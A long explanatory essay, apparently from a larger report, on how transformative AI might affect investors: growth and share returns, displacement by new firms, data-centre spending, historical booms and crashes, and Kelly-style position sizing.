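Shareholders in fast-growing countries haven't generally done better than shareholders elsewhere. Ritter compared 16 countries from 1900 to 2002 and found a correlation of −0.37 between growth in income per person and real returns on shares. (A correlation of 1 means two things always move together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) South African shares returned 6.7% a year although income per person grew by only 0.9%, while Japanese shares returned 4.1% with growth of 2.9%. *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.31 for 21 developed countries between 1900 and 2019. Chance alone would produce correlations this strong about one time in six, so these results don't show that growth hurts shareholders, but they give no sign that it helps them.

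The results depend on the data used. For emerging markets, Alpha Architect's *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?* (2014) cites a correlation of −0.41 that Ritter found for 1988 to 2011. Hsu and colleagues found +0.19 after extending the period to 2019 and replacing the Chinese shares that foreigners could buy with the better-performing ones available to Chinese investors. The result also changes when growth is measured in total instead of per person. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who maintain a record of returns going back to 1900, found a correlation of +0.51 with total growth, according to an article from *The Economist* reprinted in *The Enigma Inside The Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2014* (2014).

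Total growth includes population growth, and South Africa accounts for part of the difference. Its population rose from about 5 million in 1900 to 58 million, and its shares did very well. If AI acts like a sudden increase in the number of workers, the positive correlation might be the more relevant one, but it is weak evidence because it depends partly on one country.

Ritter gives several reasons why an economy can grow quickly without high returns for shareholders. Investors pay high prices for shares in countries they expect to grow quickly, which lowers their later returns. Competition passes most of the benefit of new technology to customers and workers. And countries often grow because people save more and put the money into new companies, whose profits don't belong to the shareholders of existing companies.

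Of the countries in these studies, China comes closest to a growth acceleration. Hsu and colleagues report that its income per person grew by 8.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, and dividends per share by 8.0%. Shareholders still earned only 5.5% a year after inflation, because share prices fell by more than a third relative to dividends. The growth reached the companies, but investors had paid too much for it in advance. Returns were 5.6% in India, where growth was 5.0%, and 9.9% in Brazil, where growth was 1.1%.

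Credit Suisse (2014), summarising work by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, reports that past growth was no guide to which shares to buy, but that perfect knowledge of future growth would have been very valuable. An investor in AI therefore has to expect more growth than current prices allow for.

### Displacement by companies that don't exist yet

Faster growth from AI could be worse for existing shareholders than China's boom was if the gains go to companies that don't exist yet. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas modelled this risk in 2012, and *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) summarises and builds on their model. New products raise total output, but they take customers from existing firms and reduce the value of some workers' skills. The profits go to the founders of new firms. An investor could insure against this by owning part of every future firm, but people who haven't started their companies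 yet have no shares to sell. Diversifying across all the companies on the market doesn't remove the risk, because innovation can hurt most of them at once. Shares that do well when new technology arrives offer partial protection, so investors accept lower average returns on them.

About 80% of the value of US companies listed in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*. Railways fell from 63% of the US market to less than 1%, but their shares beat both the market as a whole and the newer technologies that competed with them. Ritter (2005) listed railway shareholders among the losers, so the result may depend on the dates and data used. Even so, owners of a shrinking industry can do well if they buy at a low enough price and receive the profits along the way.

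### How displacement could make AI shares expensive

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asks what investors would pay for AI shares if they feared losing out to AI. AI agents wrote the body of his paper from a short outline. He wrote the preface, designed the tests that the drafts had to pass and corrected a few errors by hand.

In the model, a typical household receives part of the economy's total consumption and a small group of AI owners receives the rest. Each year there is a probability p of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total consumption is then multiplied by 1 + η, and the household's share of it is multiplied by φ, a number below 1. The household becomes poorer in a richer economy if

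φ × (1 + η) < 1

In the main example, total consumption rises by 50% and the household's share of it halves, so the household's spending falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

The household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not the stakes of founders and early investors. In a singularity, the dividends of listed AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%. This raises the listed AI companies' share of all dividends from 15% to 32%. With a gamma of 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after its spending has dropped by a quarter. Because AI shares pay most when the household most needs money, it bids up their price. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

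| Yearly probability of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a one-in-five chance that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% probability, the AI shares yield 3.8% a year and the others yield 7.5%, so the AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends. The household pays for its insurance by giving up the difference in yield in every year without a singularity. The risk of extinction lowers this premium because no share pays anything after extinction.

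The premium disappears if the gains are widely shared. In the paper's formula, a household that kept its full share of consumption would pay only about nine times dividends for either kind of stock. Government transfers would have a similar effect, since households with a safety net need less insurance. The model also assumes that listed AI companies do well in a singularity. If private firms took all the gains, listed AI stocks would hedge no better than others.

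Chen chose the model's numbers to illustrate the idea, not to match data on displacement. The S&P 500 trades at about 94 times its dividends, far above any figure in the table, so only the ratio between the two kinds of share can usefully be compared with the market. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of the gap.

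Chen also reports that the paper's Proposition 3 is wrong as written. According to the proposition, households that cannot insure themselves may rationally block AI even when it would raise total output, but this result holds only if the model excludes the risk of extinction. The price-dividend ratios come from a separate part of the model.

### What the spending on data centres implies

Wachter and Wachter start from spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. With forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027, the total for 2024 to 2027 is about $2.5 trillion.

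Their calculation assumes that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so spending $155 billion a year maintains a stock of $620 billion. If AI becomes B times as productive, companies want B times as much equipment. Over four years they have to replace a quarter of the old stock once, expand to the new size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock three times. The total comes to $2.5 trillion if B is about 2.7. Either AI productivity has risen that much, or the spending is what Wachter and Wachter's slides from May 2026 call "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

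The calculation measures what managers believe, and many managers can make the same mistake at once, as they did with fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. Some of the money may be a bet on future breakthroughs rather than a response to one that has already happened. On the other hand, including smaller data-centre companies would raise the estimate, and allowing for most of the spending coming late in the period would raise it to between 3.4 and 5. Three-quarters of the $2.5 trillion was still a forecast when Wachter and Wachter did the calculation, and none of the five companies had published formal guidance for 2027. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the result depends on assumptions about market power and the chance of further booms.

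Even if the 2.7-fold boom happens, it won't necessarily make shareholders rich. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies keep investing until the last data centre earns just its required return, which they set at 15% a year. On that assumption, this is the smallest boom that keeps the new investment from losing money. Shareholders earn more than the required return only if the boom is larger or if some companies can keep competitors out.

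The effect on the whole economy is also uncertain. AI adds about 5 percentage points to cumulative growth by 2030 if there is no further boom, about 20 if there is one more and about 58 if there are two. These outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, which come from treating 2029 and 2030 as two coin tosses. Wachter and Wachter also forecast long-run growth of about 7% a year for the AI sector, but they derive it from the price of the S&P 500, so it isn't evidence that the price is right.

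AI investment could also benefit the economy and still disappoint the people who paid for it. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), temporary overvaluation speeds up investment and leaves behind AI capital that permanently raises output. The later fall in prices would hurt people who bought near the top, and there have been many such crashes in the past.

### Which assets might capture the gains

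The evidence is best for a broad share index and gets weaker for each narrower bet. Shares beat bonds and cash in all 21 countries for which Dimson and colleagues have continuous records since 1900, and US shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation. Almost all of that record comes from economies that grew far more slowly than 10% a year. An index adds new companies once they list, but its investors pay the market price for them, after the founders have made their gains. A world index fund is also less diversified than it sounds and already includes a large bet on AI. The United States makes up about 62% of the value of the world's shares, and at the end of 2025 its market was more concentrated in a few companies than at any time in at least 100 years.

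**Listed AI companies** offer a more direct claim on the growth, but so far we know more about their spending than their eventual profits. Ritter warns that a growing industry is often a poor investment. Airlines grew enormously without making their owners rich, and cigarette companies gave their shareholders good returns even as their industry declined. Companies earn lasting profits only if rivals can't easily enter the market and the gains don't go to employees. The five companies investing most in AI are building data centres to serve many of the same customers, so strong competition is likely.

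**Private AI companies** pose the greatest displacement risk, since ordinary investors usually can't buy their shares. Some listed companies own stakes in them. *Investing for the Singularity*, a November 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon, gives rough guesses that about half of OpenAI's value and 30% of Anthropic's would flow to public companies. New funding rounds or share listings can change these proportions quickly. SpaceX, which wants to launch AI computing capacity into orbit, filed for a public share offering in May 2026. A listing gives ordinary investors access to a company's future gains but not its past ones, and it doesn't give them a stake in companies that don't exist yet. A government might also nationalise a company whose AI became too powerful. Credit Suisse notes that shareholders in China and Russia once lost everything to state expropriation.

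**Land** appeals to people who expect machines to make almost everything else abundant. If output grew by 10% a year for twenty years and land kept a 5% share of income, rents would rise 6.7-fold. If land's share fell to 2%, they would rise only 2.7-fold, or about 5% a year. Land prices could lag behind rents, because buyers discount future rents just as they discount dividends. Educating Silicon's post makes a case for land but gives no data. Being hard to produce isn't enough, since gold's price has risen by only 1.3% a year after inflation since 1900.

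**Power plants and chip factories** could become extremely valuable if AI needs more of them than anyone can build quickly. Wachter and Wachter's three scenarios imply AI data centres totalling roughly 140, 380 or 1,020 gigawatts, so demand for power could be modest or enormous. Educating Silicon predicts that the prices of power plants and chip factories will jump, then fall as AI designs better replacements. Investors would then have to choose the right time to sell as well as the right assets to buy.

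## Stock market crashes during economic and technological upheavals

Investors can correctly predict that a technology will succeed and still lose money if they pay too much for its shares. Railways, electricity and the internet all transformed the economy, yet people who bought shares near the top of each boom waited years or decades to get their money back. Economists disagree about whether such crashes come from investors' mistakes or from the way a successful technology changes risk.

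### Why share prices can fall when a technology succeeds

After internet shares collapsed in the early 2000s, financial economists wanted a better explanation than "investors went crazy", according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers one of the best-known explanations. In its model, share prices rise and then collapse even though every investor is rational and the technology works.

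At first only a few companies try the new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it fails, hardly anyone's wealth suffers, so investors demand no extra return for the risk. Uncertainty raises these companies' stock prices because growth compounds. Suppose a company worth $1 is equally likely to grow by 0% or 10% a year for twenty years. It will be worth $3.90 on average, while a company certain to grow by 5% a year will be worth only $2.70.

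As a new technology produces good results, investors expect higher profits and the price of its shares rises. But the results also make it more likely that the whole economy will switch to the technology, and everyone's wealth will then depend on how well it works. The shares will pay most when everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters least. Investors therefore discount the profits at a higher rate, and eventually the price falls even though expected profits have risen.

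Suppose everyone's wealth will also grow by either 0% or 10% a year, depending on the technology. With a gamma of 2, an extra dollar is worth 1/45 as much after twenty years of 10% growth as after twenty years of none. The company's price, measured in safe bonds that each pay $1 in twenty years, falls 71%, from 3.9 bonds to 1.1, although its expected size hasn't changed. In the model, shares in older companies fall as well. People still want the switch, because they expect to be richer in the end.

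Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 such histories, with an eight-year trial period and a gamma of 4. The economy adopted the technology in about 2% of them. In those cases, the price of the new companies relative to the capital invested in them rose and then fell. The fall lasted five years on average, and less than 1.7 years in the fastest 5% of cases. Investors in the model never expect a fall, and across all technologies they earn a fair return. The bubble is visible only to someone who already knows which technologies succeeded, so nobody can profit by predicting it.

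The theory also predicts that shares become riskier as adoption gets closer, and Pástor and Veronesi found this in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-dominated Nasdaq index tripled. Its beta, which measures how far shares tend to move when the whole market moves by 1%, doubled. US productivity growth then sped up sharply. Similarly, the beta of American railroad shares rose in the 1850s, and they fell by more than other shares before and during 1857, soon after the railroads began to expand west of the Mississippi.

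Gutierrez and Ready (*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, 2026) doubt that this mechanism explains real crashes. In the main version of the model, the whole economy must decide, on one fixed date, whether to adopt the new technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from "never" to "now", and the discount rate jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the same news only brings the expected date slightly closer, so risk rises gradually and share prices climb until adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had concluded that the fixed date made no difference, but they had checked the ratio of price to invested capital, which falls as unusually high profits fade, rather than the price itself. Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen other combinations of settings and found no bubble when companies chose their own date.

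Their second objection is that the theory requires prices to fall while profits are still rising, but internet companies' profits and share prices fell together. AI companies' profits and share prices both rose between October 2022 and December 2025, even though one survey found that about 70% of firms were already using AI. A crash in AI shares is therefore more likely to follow disappointing profits than news that AI has succeeded.

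### Three booms and how long recovery took

British railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and August 1845. Early lines had paid good dividends, and promoters rushed to copy them. In 1846 Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line, roughly three times the length of the existing network. Buyers often paid a tenth or less of a share's price at first and owed the rest, which the company collected as it built the line. Many shareholders had to sell when these payments came due. By 1850 railway shares had lost around two-thirds of their value.

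British spending on railways peaked at nearly 7% of national income in 1847. A financial crisis followed that October, when the railway companies' demands for cash coincided with heavy payments for imported grain. About a third of the authorised lines were never built, but Britain had more than 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, and its economy grew strongly afterwards. Shares outside the railways had moved much less, so investors who owned a bit of everything had less to recover. A railway investor who had lost two-thirds needed to triple what was left to break even, which takes about nineteen years at a return of 6% a year including dividends.

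The dates of the two American crashes are more exact. The table uses share prices without dividends.

| Index | Peak | Low | Fall | Back at its old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 381, September 1929 | 41, July 1932 | 89% | November 1954, after 25 years |
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,049, March 2000 | 1,114, October 2002 | 78% | April 2015, after 15 years |
| S&P 500 | 1,527, March 2000 | 777, October 2002 | 49% | May 2007, after 7 years, and lastingly in 2013 |

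The Dow rose sixfold in the eight years before its 1929 peak, while electricity and cars spread through the American economy. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading technology company of the boom, then lost about 98% of their value. Recovering from such a loss requires a fiftyfold gain, which takes 41 years at 10% a year. US output fell by about a quarter and regained its 1929 level in 1936.

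The 25 years in the table overstate how long investors in the whole market took to recover their losses. Consumer prices fell in the early 1930s, and many companies kept paying dividends. Someone who reinvested those dividends had roughly as much purchasing power at the end of 1936 as at the peak seven years earlier. Another crash in 1937 wiped out that recovery, and the investor's purchasing power did not rise permanently above its earlier peak until about 1945.

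The internet boom multiplied the Nasdaq almost sevenfold between the start of 1995 and March 2000. The crash did far less damage to the economy than the one in 1929, as the recession of 2001 was short and output fell by less than 1%. The S&P 500 took about half as long as the Nasdaq to regain its 2000 peak, but the financial crisis of 2008 then pushed it back below that level. In all three cases, investors who owned the whole market lost less than those who owned the fashionable sector. This is a good reason to diversify, but the whole market can still take much longer to recover than a household or a pension fund can wait.

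### How often a boom ends in a crash

Famous crashes are a misleading sample because people remember them better than booms that continued. The Nobel-winning economist Eugene Fama argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested this claim on US industries. Between 1928 and 2012, it found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It defined a crash as a price fall of at least 40% between any two points in the following two years. Of these cases, 21 ended in a crash and 19 did not.

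The odds of a crash depended heavily on how far the price had already risen. The table shows the share of cases that crashed in the US and in a sample of sectors in other countries.

| Rise over two years | US industries | Foreign sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including falls | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. After doubling, the 40 US industries returned 7% on average over the next year and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. The industries that crashed lost 42% over two years, while the others gained 46%. Selling early was also costly, because even the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average beforehand. The 15 US industries that had risen at least 150% did worse, trailing cash by 28% over the next two years, but the sample is small.

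Greenwood and colleagues also found that industries were more likely to crash if their shares had become more volatile, companies had issued many new shares, newer companies had outperformed older ones, or the price rise had sped up. Fast sales growth didn't help predict which US booms would last.

The results for whole countries look much more reassuring. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) studied more than forty national stock markets going back to 1900 and found 72 cases in which a market at least doubled in a single year. Only three of these markets (Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994) halved in the following year, a rate of about 4%, compared with 2% in an ordinary year. Five years after the boom, 15% of the markets stood at less than half their boom level, but 27% had at least doubled again.

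Goetzmann also counted 460 cases in which a market had doubled over three years, including the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Five years later, about 10% of these markets had halved, compared with 6% of all markets. He concludes that most booms don't end in crashes and that investors who sell whenever prices have risen a lot give up the equity premium.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because an industry is less diversified than a country's whole market, so a single disappointment can do more damage. They also measure crashes differently. Suppose a share index doubles from 100 to 200, rises to 260 and then falls to 156. Greenwood and colleagues would count this as a crash because the index fell 40% from its peak, but Goetzmann would not because it never fell below 100. Someone who bought at 200 would have lost 22%, while someone who had owned the shares since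 the start would still have a gain of 56%.

The length of the window also matters. Greenwood and colleagues used monthly prices to find the worst fall at any time in two years, while Goetzmann compared prices after one year and after five. A market that fell by half and recovered within five years would not count in his five-year figure. Goetzmann's result is more relevant to investors who can wait, and the falls along the way matter more to those who may have to sell. An investor who has borrowed to hold shares worth twice their wealth loses 80% of that wealth in a 40% fall.

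The industry results are the better guide for a fund that holds only AI companies. An index of the whole US market now falls somewhere between the cases covered by the two studies, because a few companies that depend on AI make up so much of its value.

### Markets that closed for good

The stock markets in the table of crashes could recover because they survived. Russian shareholders lost everything after the revolution of 1917, and so did shareholders in Shanghai after the Communist victory in 1949. Goetzmann included old records from the St Petersburg and Shanghai exchanges and entered a loss of 99% or 100% wherever he knew that a market had closed or a government had confiscated the shares. When he also treated every gap in the data as a total loss, markets halved more often both after booms and in ordinary times, but his main conclusion didn't change.

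Much of the evidence on shares comes from countries that avoided such upheavals. Jorion and Goetzmann's *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999) compared 39 markets between 1921 and 1996, including many that had closed for a time. US share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. These figures leave out dividends, but they suggest that American history is a poor guide to what shares normally earn. The long record by Dimson and colleagues covers only countries with continuous data, which rules out Russia and China.

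How much this bias matters depends on how widely investors spread their money. Suppose nine markets return 6% a year for fifty years and a tenth goes to zero. Someone who divided their money equally among the ten ends up with 10% less than the surviving markets' record suggests, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points a year, while someone who owned only the tenth market loses everything. World wars and financial crises can hit many markets at once, though, so spreading money between countries offers less protection than this example implies.

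Waiting for a recovery doesn't help after a total loss. A temporary market closure can also seriously harm anyone who needs cash, and even the New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914.

### What past crashes can't show

No stock market record covers a tenfold rise in growth, for example from 3% a year to 30%. The crash rates found by Greenwood and colleagues come from economies that mostly grew far more slowly than that. Their 40 cases also weren't all separate events. Four from the late 1990s (computer software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment) were all part of the internet boom.

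If everything in the economy happened five times faster, the Nasdaq's 31-month fall would shrink to about six months and its fifteen-year recovery to three years. Patient investors would not have to wait as long for prices to recover, but anyone who had borrowed to invest would have less time to react to the fall. Prices might also fall quickly and never recover if new companies took the profits of the ones investors already owned.

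These crash rates are therefore most useful for judging the risk of a boom and crash in an economy that otherwise grows normally. They provide little evidence about returns once growth has accelerated. A crash could still come before growth accelerates, because railways and the internet both kept spreading after their share prices collapsed.

### When the timing of a crash matters

In Caballero's model, a boom leaves behind a lasting stock of AI capital only if the crash doesn't come too early. As AI shifts income to the owners of capital, their extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, which makes it cheaper to maintain a large amount of AI capital.

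An economy in this model can settle in either of two lasting states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If investors price shares correctly, an economy that starts with little capital stays there, because the benefits of having a lot appear only once it is in place. Overvaluation can move the economy to the high-capital state. Investors who expect too high a return bid up share prices, high prices encourage companies to build, and the new capital gradually makes the high-capital state sustainable.

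Meanwhile, investors notice that the extra returns aren't arriving. In Caballero's example they start out expecting five percentage points a year too much, and after t years the error has shrunk to

5 / (1 + h × t)

where h measures how quickly they learn. If h is 0.05, the error takes twenty years to halve. If h is 0.5, it takes only two. If enough capital is in place before optimism fades, share prices drift down and the economy keeps growing towards the high-capital state. If optimism fades too soon, prices drop suddenly, companies stop replacing what wears out, and the economy slides back to where it began. Caballero chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and not to predict when a crash would come.

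Shareholders can lose either way. They fund the boom by consuming less while it lasts, then lose money when prices correct. Workers' wages never fall below their starting level in the model, even after a failed boom, although their share of income falls if the boom succeeds. This is more optimistic than the concentrated acceleration scenario in which wages collapse, because Caballero assumes companies add enough ordinary equipment alongside AI to keep workers productive.

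The model's assumption about how long capital lasts is a weak point when it is applied to data centres. Caballero's example assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year, which leaves 81% after four years. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, which would leave only 32%. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, but an AI crash could leave behind much less usable capital than the railway crash did. Caballero's argument is still a reason not to treat a fall in share prices as proof that the technology has failed.

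### Valuations and warnings in late 2026

US shares are about as expensive relative to dividends as they were at the peak of the internet boom, when the S&P 500's dividend yield fell to about 1.1%. Share buybacks are larger now, so the comparison exaggerates how expensive the market is. High prices are also a poor guide to when the market might fall.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. It still lists the prices of risky assets as a vulnerability. The Bank also worries that the financing of AI investment is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". More lenders and companies now depend on one another, so trouble in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread. The Bank adds that the British financial system has held up well and that disruption has not spread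 far between markets.

Companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week before the Bank of England's report came out, although prices had partly recovered by then, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. It estimates that their debts and other commitments, including those not on their balance sheets, total more than $4 trillion. Many of these commitments will fall due whether or not the expected revenue has arrived, as the unpaid part of a British railway share did.

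These swings fit Gutierrez and Ready's account, in which prices follow profits, better than Pástor and Veronesi's. Greater volatility is also one of the warning signs Greenwood and colleagues identified. They measured how many new shares companies issued but not how many bonds, so their results don't show how much the heavy borrowing adds to the risk of a crash.

Other officials have given similar warnings. On 9 November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said investors may be paying for gains that arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). On 18 November, the European Central Bank named high AI valuations among the risks to financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

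Such warnings have been hard to act on. In December 1996 the economist Robert Shiller told Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, that share prices were irrationally high. An index of the whole US market stood at 1,518 that day, rose to 3,191 by September 2000 and fell to 1,739 in March 2003, according to Advisor Perspectives' *is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017). Even at that low, the market was 15% higher than on the day of Shiller's warning. Someone who sold that day and earned 4% a year on cash would have gained more, 28%, but only after trailing the market for most of six years.

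## How large a bet should be when the odds are known

Investors can rarely tell when a crash is coming, but they can choose how much they have at stake when one comes. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what size of bet makes a gambler's money grow fastest over many rounds, and a nearly identical rule works for shares. The rule assumes the investor knows the odds, which nobody does for an economy with transformative AI, but it still shows how the best bet changes when returns and risks speed up.

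### The Kelly rule for a coin

Suppose a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. Betting everything on every flip gives the highest average outcome, but the gambler loses everything on the first tail and has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten flips. Betting a cent at a time is safe but earns almost nothing.

Kelly's answer was to bet the same fraction f of current wealth each time. A head then multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a tail multiplies it by 1 − f. If heads come up with probability p and tails with probability q, wealth grows in the long run at a rate per flip of

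p × ln(1 + f) + q × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p − q, the Kelly fraction, which is 20% for this coin. If a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the Kelly fraction is (b × p − q) / b. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 flips.

| Fraction bet on each flip | Growth per flip | Typical (median) result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | $346 | $495 |
| 10% | 1.5% | $2,279 | $9,506 |
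| 20% | 2.0% | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | $12 | $266 billion |

The average keeps rising with the size of the bet because a few very lucky gamblers win fortunes. The typical gambler who bets 40% loses money on a favourable coin, since a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $84. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006), by a mathematician who used the rule when counting cards at blackjack, explains that in the very long run, anyone who bets more than a critical fraction, about 39% for this coin, is almost certain to lose nearly everything. It also explains that a Kelly bettor will eventually overtake anyone who bets a different fixed fraction.

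### How people bet when they know the odds

Most people don't find this strategy by themselves. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and thirty minutes to bet on a simulated coin, after telling them it would land on heads 60% of the time. The players were mostly economics and finance students and young professionals at finance firms. They kept their final balance, up to a $250 limit that they learned about only when a bet could take them to it.

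In simulations, players who always bet between 10% and 20% of their money reached the limit 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% lost practically everything. The average payout was $91. Eighteen players bet all their money on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Some raised their bets after a loss to try to win the money back. The average bet was a sensible 15%, but many players kept switching between betting too little and too much. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, and two of them barely doubled their money or just broke even.

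The stakes were small, so some players may have gambled for fun, and the limit on winnings means that 20% was not exactly the best bet. Other evidence suggests that people's attitude to risk is more sensible than their betting. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found that when gains and losses multiplied subjects' wealth, they behaved roughly as if they cared about its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor does. When gains and losses were fixed sums, they behaved as if they cared about average wealth instead. But a reasonable attitude to risk isn't enough to work out how much to bet, and investors have a harder task than the players, who knew the odds and saw each result within seconds.

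### From coins to shares

Let m be the average yearly excess return on shares and s their volatility. Someone who keeps a fraction f of their wealth in shares and the rest in cash earns an average excess return of f × m, with a volatility of f × s. Since wealth grows at roughly the average return minus half the variance, its growth above the return on cash is

f × m − f² × s² / 2

Doubling the bet doubles the average gain but quadruples the cost of volatility. Growth is highest when

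f = m / s²

With m = 4% and s = 20%, s² is 0.04 and the best f is 1. The investor puts everything in shares and borrows nothing, and wealth grows 2% a year faster than cash. Holding half as much in shares, known as half Kelly, still gives 1.5%. An investor who borrows to hold twice their wealth in shares gets no growth above cash, because the loss from volatility cancels the extra return.

On these numbers, a year in the stock market is about as good a bet as one flip of the 60% coin, which has an average gain of 20% of the stake and a standard deviation of 98%, a ratio of return to risk of about 0.2. Haghani and Dewey report that many market observers expect roughly this ratio from shares in future, down from about 0.33 over the previous fifty years.

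The investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) points out that m has to be the simple average of yearly returns, not the compound growth rate that funds often advertise. In the example, shares have an average excess return of 4% but grow only 2% faster than cash. An investor who put 2% in the formula would hold half as much in shares as they should.

The best bet also depends on the cost of borrowing. Thorp estimated an average return of 11% for the S&P 500, a volatility of 15% and a cash rate of 6%, which makes the best bet 2.2 times the investor's wealth. If borrowing costs 8%, it falls to 1.3 times.

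### The chance of a large loss

Even at the Kelly fraction, the ride is rough. If an investor holds a multiple c of the Kelly fraction, the chance that their wealth will ever fall to a share x of its starting value is

x^(2/c − 1)

This formula from Thorp assumes that prices move smoothly, that the investor adjusts the portfolio constantly and that cash earns nothing. If cash earns interest, the formula gives the chance that the portfolio falls to x times what the money would have been worth in cash. The table applies the formula to the standard example.

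| Multiple of Kelly | Growth above cash | Chance of ever losing 20% | Chance of ever losing 50% | Chance of ever losing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9% | 21% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 51% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 93% | 79% | 58% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Half Kelly and one and a half times Kelly give the same growth, but the larger bet is more than six times as likely to halve the investor's money. If cash earns 2% a year after inflation, a full Kelly investor's chance of ever seeing their purchasing power halve falls from 50% to 25%.

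These odds cover only falls below the starting amount. Someone who invests for long enough will eventually lose half from some later peak, even with a small bet. *A Rational Risk Policy?* cites research by Rej and colleagues showing that managers and investors underestimate how long and deep normal losses can be. Thorp found that most gamblers and investors he knew preferred something close to half Kelly, which gives up a quarter of the growth above cash in exchange for much smaller losses and some protection if they overestimate m.

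### Samuelson's objection and Merton's formula

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that fast growth of wealth is the wrong goal for most people. In his 1979 essay *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson 2011), he accepts that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than he will if they both play long enough. But he would rather bet according to his own taste for risk, because a high chance of finishing ahead doesn't make up for how badly things might go otherwise.

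Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule but gives an example that helps Samuelson's case. He simulated 1,000 series of 700 bets, starting each series with $1,000. Each bet had an average profit of 14%. The median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269 and the median half Kelly bettor with $8,043. One in six Kelly bettors ended with more than a hundred times their starting money, against one in a thousand at half Kelly. But 13% of the Kelly bettors lost money, and the unluckiest was left with $18. At half Kelly, under 5% lost money and the worst result was $145.

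The long run can also be longer than a lifetime. In the standard example, a full Kelly investor needs 100 years to have an 84% chance of being ahead of cash, while a half Kelly investor needs 44. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the Kelly strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead when bets are risky.

Ziemba agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory, but argues that Kelly betting is still very useful to people who make many favourable bets and can bear large swings, and that others can bet a fraction of the Kelly amount. In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson suggested that half Kelly better fits the data on how people behave.

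A formula by Robert Merton, another Nobel laureate, largely settles the disagreement. It adds the investor's risk aversion, gamma:

f = m / (gamma × s²)

Someone with a gamma of 1 should bet the full Kelly fraction, and someone with a gamma of 2 should bet half of it. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) explains that the best portfolio for any investor with constant risk aversion is a fixed multiple of Kelly. In the standard example, an investor with a gamma of 4 keeps 25% in shares and has a less than 1% chance of ever losing half relative to cash. Kelly's rule is still useful for these investors as an upper limit, because betting more than Kelly adds risk and reduces long-run growth.

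### What happens when everything speeds up

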